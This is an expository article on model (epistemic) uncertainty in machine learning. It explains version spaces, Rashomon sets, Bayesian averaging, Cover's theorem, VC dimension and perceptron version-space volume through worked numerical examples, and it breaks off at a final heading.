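# Model uncertainty when many hypotheses fit the training data, and how it changes with the richness of the model class

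## What it means for several models to fit the same data

Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about a prediction that comes from not knowing which model is right. In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into a prediction. A learning method chooses a model by how well it fits a set of training examples. Usually more than one model fits a finite set of examples, and models that match every example can still give different predictions for new inputs.

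*Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, illustrates how several models can fit the same data with two kinds of points on a plane. Many straight lines separate the two kinds, and so do models from other families. The models a learning method can choose from form its hypothesis class, or model class, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of one architecture. One class is richer than another if it can produce more patterns of inputs and outputs.

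### Four points on a number line

Suppose four training points lie on a number line from 0 to 10, with negative points at 1 and 2 and positive points at 5 and 6. The hypothesis class is the set of all thresholds, where a threshold labels everything above it positive and everything below it negative. Every threshold between 2 and 5 labels all four points correctly, so infinitely many models fit the data.

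Whether they disagree depends on the new point. At 8 all of them predict positive. At 3 they split: a threshold at 2.5 puts 3 on the positive side, and a threshold at 4 puts it on the negative side. If all positions of the threshold were equally plausible beforehand, the survivors spread evenly from 2 to 5 and one third of them lie below 3. The probability that 3 is positive is then 1/3. Entropy, the usual measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, turns this into bits:

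−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.918

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

In a richer class, the positive region is an interval with two ends. The lower end must still lie between 2 and 5, but the upper end can lie anywhere above 6. An interval from 4 to 7 makes 8 negative, and an interval from 4 to 9 makes it positive, so the data no longer determine the label of 8. Every point below 2 is still negative, because an interval containing both that point and 5 would also contain the negative point at 2. Every point between 5 and 6 is still positive.

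If a hypothesis can use two intervals, the same data no longer determine the labels of even those points. A tiny interval can sit around 1.5, between the two negative points, while the other covers 5 and 6. Or one interval can cover 5 and the other 6, with a gap at 5.5. Every unseen point can now be either positive or negative, but not every combination of labels is possible. For example, making 1.5 positive and 5.5 negative would take three intervals.

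*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives a similar example in the plane. If the positive region must be a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, all fitting rectangles agree on two of three new points. Once the rectangles may tilt, they disagree on all three. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) states the general expectation that a larger hypothesis class has higher epistemic uncertainty and needs more data to resolve it. Part of this follows logically when models must fit the data perfectly. A larger class that contains the smaller one keeps all the old fitting models and may add new ones, so any point on which the old ones disagreed stays uncertain. Logic alone does not determine how much weight the disagreement deserves.

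The models in a class can all agree on a prediction and still be wrong. If the true positive region runs from 4 to 7, every threshold that fits the data wrongly labels 8 as positive. The small class has no uncertainty at 8 only because it doesn't include the true interval.

### Version spaces and Rashomon sets

The models in a class that make no error on the training data form its version space. Mitchell introduced the term in *Version Spaces* (1977), where he wanted a program to learn general rules from positive and negative examples. His method keeps every rule that agrees with the examples so far and removes those that conflict with each new one. He applied it to Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. A version space can be described without listing every model in it. In the threshold example, the two limits, 2 and 5, describe the whole space, and a new negative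 point at 3 would move the lower limit to 3.

One wrong label can empty a version space. Suppose that a fifth training point, at 5.5, carries a negative label. No threshold fits all five points any more, but many thresholds make only one mistake. Real data are usually of this sort, and the useful set is then a looser one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models f in the class whose training loss L satisfies

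L(f) ≤ L(best model in the class) + θ,

where the tolerance θ is the modeller's choice. A tolerance of 0.01 admits every model within one percentage point of the best one's error rate. An earlier definition, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), measures the tolerance from a fixed reference model instead. If some model fits perfectly and the tolerance is zero, the Rashomon set is the version space.

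With the odd point at 5.5, the thresholds that make one mistake lie between 2 and 5 or between 5.5 and 6. This set has two separate pieces, and Semenova and colleagues point out that Rashomon sets in general need not be connected. Two intervals can fit all five points by leaving a gap at 5.5. The best error rate in that richer class is zero, so at zero tolerance none of the old thresholds stay in the set. Enlarging the class can therefore remove members from a Rashomon set, because they are compared with a lower best error rate, but it never removes members from a version space.

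The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon Effect" for cases where many different equations within one class of functions reach about the same minimum error. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same incident. Breiman's main example was choosing five of 30 candidate variables for a linear regression, which can be done in about 140,000 ways. Generally, many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the smallest squared error, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

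Breiman did not present the observation as new. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that he quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned that data often point "with almost equal emphasis on several possible models". Computers have since become powerful enough to list all the good models in some classes, such as small decision trees.

### Putting weights on the models

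A version space sorts models into possible and impossible. Bayesian methods grade them. The prior is the weight that each model has before the data come in, and the posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' theorem makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the probability that the model gives to the data:

p(h | data) ∝ p(h) · p(data | h)

For the thresholds, p(data | h) is 1 if the threshold fits the data and 0 otherwise. The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled to total 1, which gives the earlier figure of one third at 3. The thesis chapter *The Language of Uncertainty* traces this step in neural networks to a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, who put a uniform prior over a network's possible weights and set the probability of every setting inconsistent with the data to zero.

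A Bayesian predicts by averaging the predictions of all models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This Bayesian model average is a single probability, so it doesn't distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty about which model is right. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who knows that a coin is fair predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every bias equally likely.

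The first person faces aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, which would remain even if the right model were known. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), list noisy sensors, random processes and disagreement between human labellers among its causes. The second person also has epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate purely epistemic uncertainty with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader who doesn't know Swahili may find the two answers equally likely, but can look up the right one in a dictionary, which isn't possible for the outcome of a coin toss.

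Many texts define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes this definition, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that "reducible" is meaningless until one states which resource may change. Defining epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the right model avoids this problem.

"Model uncertainty" also has more than one meaning. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reserve it for uncertainty about which hypothesis class to use, and call uncertainty about the best member of a given class "approximation uncertainty". Deep learning researchers, including Valdenegro-Toro and Tran and colleagues, usually treat "model uncertainty" and "epistemic uncertainty" as synonyms.

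### Measuring disagreement in bits

The usual number for epistemic uncertainty subtracts one entropy from another. Take the entropy of the averaged prediction, which stands for the total uncertainty. Then take the entropy of each model's own prediction and average those, which stands for the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part:

epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

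In information theory, this difference is the mutual information between the outcome and the model, which is how much one would expect to learn about the outcome from being told which model is right. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) used it to choose which example to label next, and interpreted it as disagreement because it is large where models drawn from the posterior differ most in their predictions.

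Suppose two models have equal weight, and one gives a new input a probability of 0.9 of being positive while the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model on its own has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from even odds. The epistemic part is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both models instead predict 0.5, the total is still 1 bit, but each model alone also has an entropy of 1 bit. The epistemic part is then zero, because knowing which model is right would not reduce the uncertainty. Each threshold gives a definite answer and has no entropy of its own, so all of the 0.918 bits at 3 are epistemic.

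Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but doubt that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. A person who considers every value of a probability from 0 to 1 equally likely gets a score of only 0.279 bits, although one would expect such complete ignorance to score highest. A person who is sure that the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, and considers the two equally likely, gets the full bit. Mutual information is therefore a poor measure of ignorance in general. It does rank the two cases correctly as a measure of disagreement, since a model that is sure of "yes" and a model that is sure of "no" disagree as much as two models can.

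### Different functions and different parameter settings

Counting models requires deciding when two models are the same. Write the threshold rule as "positive if w·x > c". The settings w = 1, c = 3 and w = 2, c = 6 look different, but both put the threshold at 3, so they give the same prediction for every input. Neural networks have this redundancy on a large scale. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the predictions. The parameters can therefore remain uncertain even when the function is known. Young cites work by Rügamer on this case in overparameterized networks, which have enough parameters to fit the training data in many ways. Models can disagree about a new input only if their functions differ.

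Different functions may also agree on all the training points, as all members of a version space do. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a count that treats two models as one if they give the same predictions on the training data. This is useful for measuring how many ways there are to be nearly right on that data, but it ignores differences between and beyond the training points, where thresholds at 2.5 and 4 give different predictions.

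### Four quantities that can move separately

When a hypothesis class becomes richer, four things may change:

- the set of fitting models, whether version space or Rashomon set
- the share of the whole class that this set takes up, which for a Rashomon set is the Rashomon ratio
- the disagreement among the models when the posterior supplies the weights
- the disagreement measured in an ensemble, a handful of models from separate training runs

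The number line example shows how they differ. It uses the four original training points, and the prior in each class is uniform over all ways to place the ends of the positive region between 0 and 10.

| Hypothesis class | Share of the class that fits | Disagreement at 3 | Disagreement at 5.5 | Disagreement at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 30% | 0.918 bits | 0 | 0 |
| One interval | 24% | 0.918 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
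| Two intervals | 16% | 0.953 bits | 0.261 bits | 1 bit |

The set of fitting models grows at each step while its share of the class shrinks, but this share does not always shrink as a class gets richer. Semenova and colleagues studied decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree on 52 data sets. The Rashomon ratio, which measures this share, rose or stayed about level as long as the richer class reduced the training error, and fell once the error stopped improving.

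Disagreement under the posterior does not track either the set of fitting hypotheses or their share of the class. At 8, it rises from 0 to 1 bit with the first enrichment of the class and stays there after the second. At 5.5, fitting hypotheses in the two-interval class disagree, but only about 4% of the posterior weight is on "negative". The prior matters as much as the class. If both thresholds and intervals are allowed but thresholds start with 99% of the weight, the disagreement at 8 is about 0.04 bits instead of 1, even though every fitting interval is still in the version space.

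An ensemble's disagreement also depends on the training method. Suppose the method always places the threshold midway between the nearest negative and positive points. It returns 3.5 on every run, so an ensemble of a hundred models shows no disagreement at 3, where the posterior has 0.918 bits of uncertainty. Young proves that something similar can happen to ensembles of trained predictors. Under some training regimes, their disagreement falls to zero while the posterior's stays positive, and under others it depends on how widely the starting weights vary.

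## Counting arguments: how many ways a class can separate the data

### A class with no restriction

Three binary inputs, such as yes-or-no questions about a patient, can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. A rule labels each combination positive or negative, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If the hypothesis class contains all of them and the training data give the labels of five combinations, the other three can be labeled in 2³ = 8 ways, which leaves eight rules in the version space. On each unseen combination, four of these rules predict positive and four predict negative, because each rule can be paired with another that differs from it only on that combination.

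If all rules have equal weight, each unseen combination has 1 bit of uncertainty, as much as before any data was seen. Two more examples would reduce the version space to two rules, which would still give different outputs for the last combination.

Now suppose the class contains only eight rules: copy one of the three inputs, reverse one of them, always predict positive, or always predict negative. If the combinations 000, 001 and 010 are negative and 100 and 101 are positive, only "copy the first input" fits, and it predicts a label for each of the three remaining combinations. The version space is one rule out of eight, compared with eight out of 256 in the full class, which is more rules but a smaller share of the class.

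As with the thresholds on the number line, this certainty comes from leaving rules out, and it is misplaced if the true rule was left out. Mitchell concluded that a learner without prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying inputs it hasn't seen. It needs an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some fitting models over others. One of his examples has 96 possible inputs and therefore 2⁹⁶ possible rules, but his learner could choose from only 973 of them.

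*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) follows Mitchell in distinguishing two kinds of bias. A restriction bias leaves models out of the class, and a preference bias keeps them in but favours some over others. We can measure a restriction's strength by counting the labellings it still allows.

### Cover's theorem

N points have 2^N possible labellings, since each point can be positive or negative. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force, counted how many of them lines, planes and many curved boundaries can produce. The result became known as Cover's theorem through a journal version of 1965:

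C(N, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(N−1, k)

Here d is the number of adjustable weights in the boundary, and binom(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A line in the plane has the equation w₁x + w₂y + w₃ = 0, so d = 3.

The theorem requires the points to be in general position, which means that no d of them lie on one boundary of the given kind. For lines, no three points may lie on the same line. Points drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability 1. Real data may violate it, for example because measurements are rounded, and then fewer labellings are possible. Apart from this condition, the positions of the points don't affect the number of labellings, so lines can label ten points on a circle in as many ways as any other ten points in general position.

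The proof adds one point at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short version of it. Take a labelling of N points that some boundary produces, and add a new point. There are two cases:

- Some boundary that fits the old points passes through the new one. A tiny shift to either side then gives the new point either label, so the old labelling has two extensions.
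- No fitting boundary passes through the new point. All of them then leave it on the same side, so the old labelling has one extension.

The second case relies on a small lemma. If two boundaries fit the old points but put the new point on opposite sides, we can gradually change the weights of the first into those of the second. Every mixture along the way still separates the old points, and one passes through the new point.

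The new total is therefore the old total plus the number of labellings in the first case. Passing through a given point imposes one linear equation on the weights, which uses up one of them and leaves d − 1 free. This gives the recurrence

C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

One point can have two labels, so C(1, d) = 2, and with no weights there are no separable labellings, so C(N, 0) = 0. Binomial coefficients follow the same addition rule in Pascal's triangle, and applying the recurrence repeatedly gives the sum in the theorem. For four points and lines, the recurrence gives C(4, 3) = C(3, 3) + C(3, 2) = 8 + 6 = 14 labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are those that make one diagonal positive and the other negative.

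Cover traced the argument to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which planes through the origin cut a space. Similarly, if the d weights are treated as coordinates, each training point defines a plane that separates the weights that classify it as positive from those that classify it as negative. N such planes cut the space of weights into C(N, d) regions, and each region is the version space of one labelling.

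The theorem also covers curves, because the proof only needs the boundary's equation to be linear in its weights. One can add x², xy and y² to the inputs x and y and separate the points with a hyperplane in the larger space. In the original plane, this boundary is a conic, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, with d = 6. Cubic curves have d = 10.

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This probability is 1 when N is at most d and 1/2 when N = 2d. For large d, it drops steeply from near 1 to near 0 around N = 2d, so Cover proposed 2d, or two points per weight, as the capacity of such a family. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting Function Theorem for Multi-Layer Networks*, extended the count to networks of threshold units. For some arrangements of the points, which occur with positive probability under random sampling, a network with n inputs and h units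 in its first hidden layer allows as many labellings as a single unit with hn + 1 weights. Its capacity in Cover's sense is again two points per weight.

### When a new point is ambiguous

A new point is ambiguous if one boundary that fits the data makes it positive and another makes it negative. The proof of the theorem already contains the number of labellings for which this happens. They are the ones with a fitting boundary through the new point, and there are C(N, d−1) of them. If all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is

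C(N, d−1) / C(N, d).

For ten points and straight lines, C(10, 3) = 2(1 + 9 + 36) = 92 and C(10, 2) = 2(1 + 9) = 20, so the probability is 20/92, or 22%. For conics it is 512/764, or 67%, and for cubics it is 1,022/1,024, or 99.8%.

| Boundary | Weights d | Separable labellings of 10 points | Ambiguous after 10 points | Ambiguous after 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 3 | 92 of 1,024 | 22% | 2.0% |
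| Conics | 6 | 764 of 1,024 | 67% | 5.2% |
| Cubics | 10 | 1,024 of 1,024 | 99.8% | 9.8% |

Ambiguity rises down each column and falls with more data. With 15 weights, quartic curves would leave every new point ambiguous after ten points.

When N and d are both large, only their ratio N/d matters. The probability of ambiguity tends to 1 if the ratio is at most 2, and to

1 / (N/d − 1)

if it is higher. The reason lies in the two sums, which differ only in their last term. Below a ratio of 2, both sums run past the middle of the binomial coefficients, where nearly all of the total lies, so one more term makes almost no difference. Above 2, both stop while the coefficients are still growing. Near the end of the sum, each coefficient is about N/d − 1 times the one before it, and dropping the last term shrinks the whole sum by about this factor.

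When d is large, a random labelling of three points per weight is almost never separable. In the rare cases where it is, about half of all new points are still ambiguous. It takes eleven points per weight to bring that fraction down to 10%, which Cover considered a surprisingly large number of examples.

If all separable labellings are equally likely, the probability that a new point is ambiguous does not depend on where it lies. Suppose three training points form a triangle and the class boundaries are lines. All eight labellings of the corners are separable, and six of them leave the new point ambiguous. If the new point is in the middle of the triangle, the two exceptions are the labellings in which all three corners agree. If it is far beyond one side, the exceptions are those in which the opposite corner differs from the other two. The probability of ambiguity is 3/4 in both cases, although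 most people would be more confident about the point in the middle.

Real labels are rarely a random choice from the separable labelings. Cover set aside "bunching according to category" and the fact that training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between the two groups. Both can make a new point easier to predict than his formula implies. The formula also counts a point as ambiguous if even one boundary that fits the training data classifies it differently from the rest, however little weight that boundary would have under a sensible prior.

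### The growth function and VC dimension

Cover's count applies to boundaries that are linear in their weights. For any other class, the growth function G(N) is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on N points, over all possible placements of the points. On the number line, thresholds with the positive side above them can label N points in N + 1 ways, because the threshold can take N + 1 different positions relative to the points. A single interval gives N(N+1)/2 + 1 labellings. Two intervals can produce every labelling in which the positive points form at most two unbroken runs. On 100 points, the three classes produce 101, 5,051 and about 4.1 million labellings, out of more than 10³⁰ possible labellings.

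The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points, in some placement, that the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold labels the lower of two points positive and the upper one negative. It is 2 for one interval, which can't label three points in order as positive, negative, positive. It is 4 for two intervals. For the families in Cover's theorem it is d, because C(d, d) = 2^d but C(d+1, d) = 2^(d+1) − 2.

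The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but not always. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. If α is large enough, the wave oscillates so fast that it can match any labelling of suitably placed points. The VC dimension of a single threshold unit is half its capacity of two points per weight, but Kowalczyk noted that in large threshold networks the VC dimension exceeds the capacity.

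Sauer's lemma, which Sauer, Shelah and Perles found independently, uses the VC dimension v to limit the growth function:

G(N) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{v} binom(N, i)

The proof resembles Cover's. We remove one point, count the labellings of the rest, and add the number of those that extend to both labels of the removed point. If this second group could label some v points in every way, the whole class could label those points and the removed one in every way, contradicting its VC dimension of v. The second group therefore has a VC dimension of at most v − 1, which gives the same kind of recurrence.

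For N above v, the bound grows no faster than the v-th power of N, whereas the number of all labellings doubles with each new point. Either a class can produce all 2^N labellings for every N, or its growth function is eventually bounded by a polynomial. A class with finite VC dimension therefore cannot produce most labellings of a large data set, so finding a model that fits is evidence that the labels follow a pattern the class can express.

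### How wrong a fitting model can be

Counting can also limit the errors of the models in a version space. Suppose the class H is finite, and the m training examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs. Call a model bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of the inputs from this source. A bad model gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε. It gets all m right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad models, so the probability that any of them fits all the data is at most |H| e^(−εm). Setting this equal to an acceptable risk of failure δ and solving for ε gives

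ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model that fits the data has an error rate of at most ε.

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a class of 1,000 models is (6.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 1%. For a class of 2^1000 models it is (693 + 3)/1,000, or about 70%, which is useless because coin flips are wrong only half the time. The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, so making a class a thousand times larger raises the bound by only 0.7 percentage points. A class of 2^1000 models can include one for each labelling of 1,000 points, in which case knowing the labels of some points doesn't restrict the labels of the others.

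If two models disagree about an input with two possible labels, one of them must be wrong. Any two fitting models therefore disagree on at most 2ε of inputs, or about 2% for the class of 1,000. Many inputs can still be ambiguous in Cover's sense. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely inputs, and each rule in the class makes exactly one of them positive, except for one rule that makes them all negative. After 1,000 different inputs have turned out negative, 9,001 rules still fit. Each of the 9,000 unseen inputs is ambiguous because one of the remaining rules makes it positive. Yet any two of these rules differ on at most two inputs, and if the remaining rules are weighted equally, the probability that a given unseen input is positive is 1 in 9,001.

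Infinite classes need the growth function instead of |H|. The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only the labels of 2m points matter. A standard version of the resulting bound is

ε = 2 (log₂ G(2m) + log₂(2/δ)) / m.

Lines in the plane can label 2,000 points in about 4 million ways. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, every line that fits has an error of at most about 5%, even though there are infinitely many lines. If a class can label the 2,000 points in every possible way, the formula gives an error bound above 400%, so it guarantees nothing. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the general result, published by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1971, that a guarantee of this kind, valid for every possible source of data, exists if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

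### Why a version space can only grow

The families in Cover's table are nested. A line is a conic whose second-degree terms have zero weight, and a conic is a cubic whose third-degree terms have zero weight. As on the number line, every model in the smaller class that fits the data is also in the larger class, so any input that is ambiguous under the smaller class is also ambiguous under the larger one. This holds for every data set, however the labels were produced.

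However, a class with a higher VC dimension may leave less ambiguity than a class it doesn't contain. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3, and rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have one of 4. Suppose the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) are positive and (−5, 5) is negative. Every rectangle that contains both positive points also contains (0, 1), so every rectangle that fits the data labels it positive. Half-planes leave its label ambiguous, because some boundary lines that fit the data pass below (0, 1) and others pass above it.

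### Networks that fit random labels

Neural networks are so flexible that these bounds are of little use for them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a random one. They then trained standard networks on it with the same settings as for the true labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.8% on the test images, about as well as guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, but scored between 86% and 89% on the test images, depending on which standard techniques against overfitting they used.

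Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, a larger Inception network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels from 1,000 categories without adjustment of its settings.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n different points with d coordinates each. The network uses d weights to project the points onto a line, where they have n distinct positions. It then applies n units, each of which outputs zero up to some position and rises linearly after it. The first unit starts just before the first point, the second between the first and second points, and so on. Each unit affects only its own point and those further along, so we can set the n output weights one after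 another to give every point the desired value. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 coordinates each, 103,072 parameters are enough.

An error bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples has to hold for random labels as well as true ones. The network that fitted the random labels was wrong on about 90% of new images, so no valid bound of this type can be below about 90%, even for the network that was wrong on only 11%. Applying the bound only to the part of the class that training reaches does not solve the problem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, this part is also too rich for a useful bound, because it includes the networks that fit random labels.

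They stress that the classical theorems remain true. A guarantee that holds for every possible source of data requires a limited class, but a rich class may still do well on the kinds of data people collect. They also cite the theorist Mikhail Belkin's remark that the random-label results don't yet rule out bounds that use properties of the particular data, such as the distance between the points and the boundary.

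The construction with 2n + d parameters implies that a network with 123,072 parameters can fit all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the true labels for the 50,000 training images and any labels for the 10,000 test images. The version space of this class therefore includes networks at every possible test accuracy, from 0% to 100%, and every test image is ambiguous by Cover's criterion.

Ordinary training finds networks that classify most new examples correctly, so it must favour some of the networks that fit the training data over others. Zhang and colleagues identified such a preference in linear models, where stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, settles on a solution with small weights. Many researchers call such preferences a bias towards simplicity and use it to explain why large networks generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the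 simplicity of a whole class of models. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model with low error on new data.

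## Bayesian theory: how much weight each fitting model gets

Bayesian theory assigns a weight to each model that fits the data, whereas counting gives only the number of such models. It starts with a prior over the models and uses the rules of probability to derive their weights given the data.

### From the prior to a prediction

The product rule gives two ways to write the probability that model h is right and that the data D occur:

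p(h) · p(D | h) = p(D) · p(h | D)

Dividing by p(D) gives the posterior:

p(h | D) = p(h) · p(D | h) / p(D)

The sum rule then gives the Bayesian model average, here for a label y of a new input x:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) · p(h | D)

For models with continuous parameters, an integral replaces the sum. Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, calls the equation uncontroversial and contrasts it with ordinary training, which uses only one setting of the weights. Disputes are about the prior and the assumption that one of the models is right.

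If the labels contain no noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space, as in the threshold example. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1991) calls the total prior weight of the version space its volume, V. A fitting model h with prior weight p(h) has posterior weight p(h)/V. Any preference among fitting models therefore comes from the prior, and a model that starts with ten times the weight of another keeps that advantage as long as both fit.

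With noisy labels, models are eliminated gradually. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Bayes' rule then multiplies a model's weight by 0.9 for every training label it matches and by 0.1 for every one it misses, so each additional error divides its weight by nine. In the number line example with the odd negative point at 5.5, the best thresholds make one mistake and some pairs of intervals make none. If one of these thresholds and a perfect fit had equal prior weights, the threshold would end up with a ninth of the perfect fit's weight. A Rashomon set would either include the threshold fully or leave it out.

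### One fitting model or a vote of all of them

Haussler and colleagues compare two ways to use the posterior. The Bayes learner weights each model's prediction by its posterior probability and chooses the label with the larger total. The Gibbs learner draws one model at random from the posterior and uses its prediction.

Let q be the posterior weight behind the less likely label, and suppose that the true model is drawn at random from the prior. The vote is then wrong with probability q. The Gibbs learner is wrong when exactly one of its model and the true model is on the minority side, which has probability 2q(1 − q), so it is never wrong more than twice as often as the vote. At 3 on the number line, where one third of the thresholds predict positive, the vote is wrong 33% of the time and the Gibbs learner 44%. But the Gibbs learner always uses a model from the class, whereas the vote may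 produce a rule that no single model in the class can express.

The quantity 2q(1 − q) is also the probability that two models drawn from the posterior disagree, so the Gibbs error measures weighted disagreement. With noise-free labels, the mutual information measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction in bits, and Haussler and colleagues prove that the Gibbs error is at most half of this entropy. At 3, half of 0.918 bits is 0.459, just above the Gibbs error of 0.444.

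The total information a learner can expect from m labels is the entropy of the possible labellings under the prior, which is at most the logarithm of their number. The growth function bounds that number, and so limits the learner's total uncertainty over the sequence. A richer class has a higher limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labellings. On 100 points, the limit is 6.7 bits for thresholds, 12.3 for one interval and 22 for two intervals. A Gibbs learner that predicts the 100 labels one after another makes on average at most 3.3, 6.2 and 11 mistakes, respectively.

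For a class of VC dimension v, Haussler and colleagues bound the average error after m examples by v/m for the vote and 2v/m for the Gibbs learner. These bounds hold for any prior, as long as the true model is drawn from it. They cover the average model that fits the data, whereas the previous section's bounds cover the worst one.

### Gardner's volume

Physicists have calculated how large the version space typically is for a perceptron, a single threshold unit that predicts positive if w·x > 0. Only the direction of its N-dimensional weight vector w matters, so the possible models form the surface of a sphere, and the prior is uniform over it. A "teacher" perceptron, drawn from the same prior, labels random inputs. Each labelled input rules out one hemisphere.

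The Gardner volume Z, named after the physicist Elizabeth Gardner, is the fraction of the sphere that remains after all P examples. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that it equals p(D), the denominator of Bayes' theorem. They let N and P grow together and keep their ratio α = P/N, the number of examples per dimension, fixed. The calculation has four steps:

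1. Z behaves like a product of many random factors, so a few unusual data sets can dominate its average. Its logarithm behaves like a sum, and the average of ln Z describes a typical data set.
2. The average of a logarithm is hard to compute directly. The "replica trick" replaces it with the limit of (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n goes to 0, where the angle brackets denote an average over data sets. For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the volume available to n copies of the perceptron that all fit the same data.
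3. Averaging over the random inputs leaves an expression that depends only on overlaps. The overlap q is the cosine of the angle between two copies, and r is the cosine of the angle between a copy and the teacher.
4. The physicists assume that all pairs of copies have the same overlap, let n go to zero and solve for the values of q and r that dominate when N is large.

The teacher comes from the same prior as the learner's models, so it is statistically indistinguishable from another draw from the posterior, and q equals r. Two perceptrons at an angle θ disagree on the inputs between their boundaries, which are a fraction θ/π of all inputs. The angle between the teacher and a draw from the posterior is arccos(r), so the Gibbs error is arccos(r)/π.

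For large α, a problem set by Rosenow and Kühn (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, gives 1 − r ≈ 1.926/α². The angle is then about √(2 × 1.926)/α ≈ 1.96/α, and dividing it by π gives an error of about 0.625/α. Haussler and colleagues report the same error to two digits. For the vote, they report an error of 0.44/α, lower by a factor of √2.

The Gibbs error is about 3.1% at 20 examples per dimension and about 1.6% at 40. Between these two points, ln Z falls by about ln 2 per dimension, so the version space shrinks by a factor of roughly 2^N. With 100 weights that factor is about 10³⁰, while the disagreement only halves. For a fixed number of examples m, the error is 0.625N/m, so doubling the number of weights doubles the disagreement. The larger perceptron also has a harder task in this comparison, because its teacher has twice as many weights too.

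Lucibello and Malatesta also treat perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1. At about 1.245 examples per weight, the error drops abruptly to zero, because typically only the teacher still fits. With continuous weights, the error keeps falling but never reaches zero. Identifying a teacher with N binary weights takes at least N examples, because specifying it takes N bits and each label supplies at most one.

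Cover's theorem gives the number of cells into which the examples divide the sphere, and Gardner's calculation gives their size. Weigt and Engel (1996), in *Multifractality and percolation in the coupling space of perceptrons*, combine the two. Most cells are so small that together they fill a negligible part of the sphere, and a random teacher almost always lies in one of the larger, rarer cells. Cover's formula for ambiguous points weights every separable labelling equally, whereas a uniform prior over perceptrons weights each labelling in proportion to the size of its cell. The two assumptions therefore describe different kinds of data.

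### A formula for linear regression

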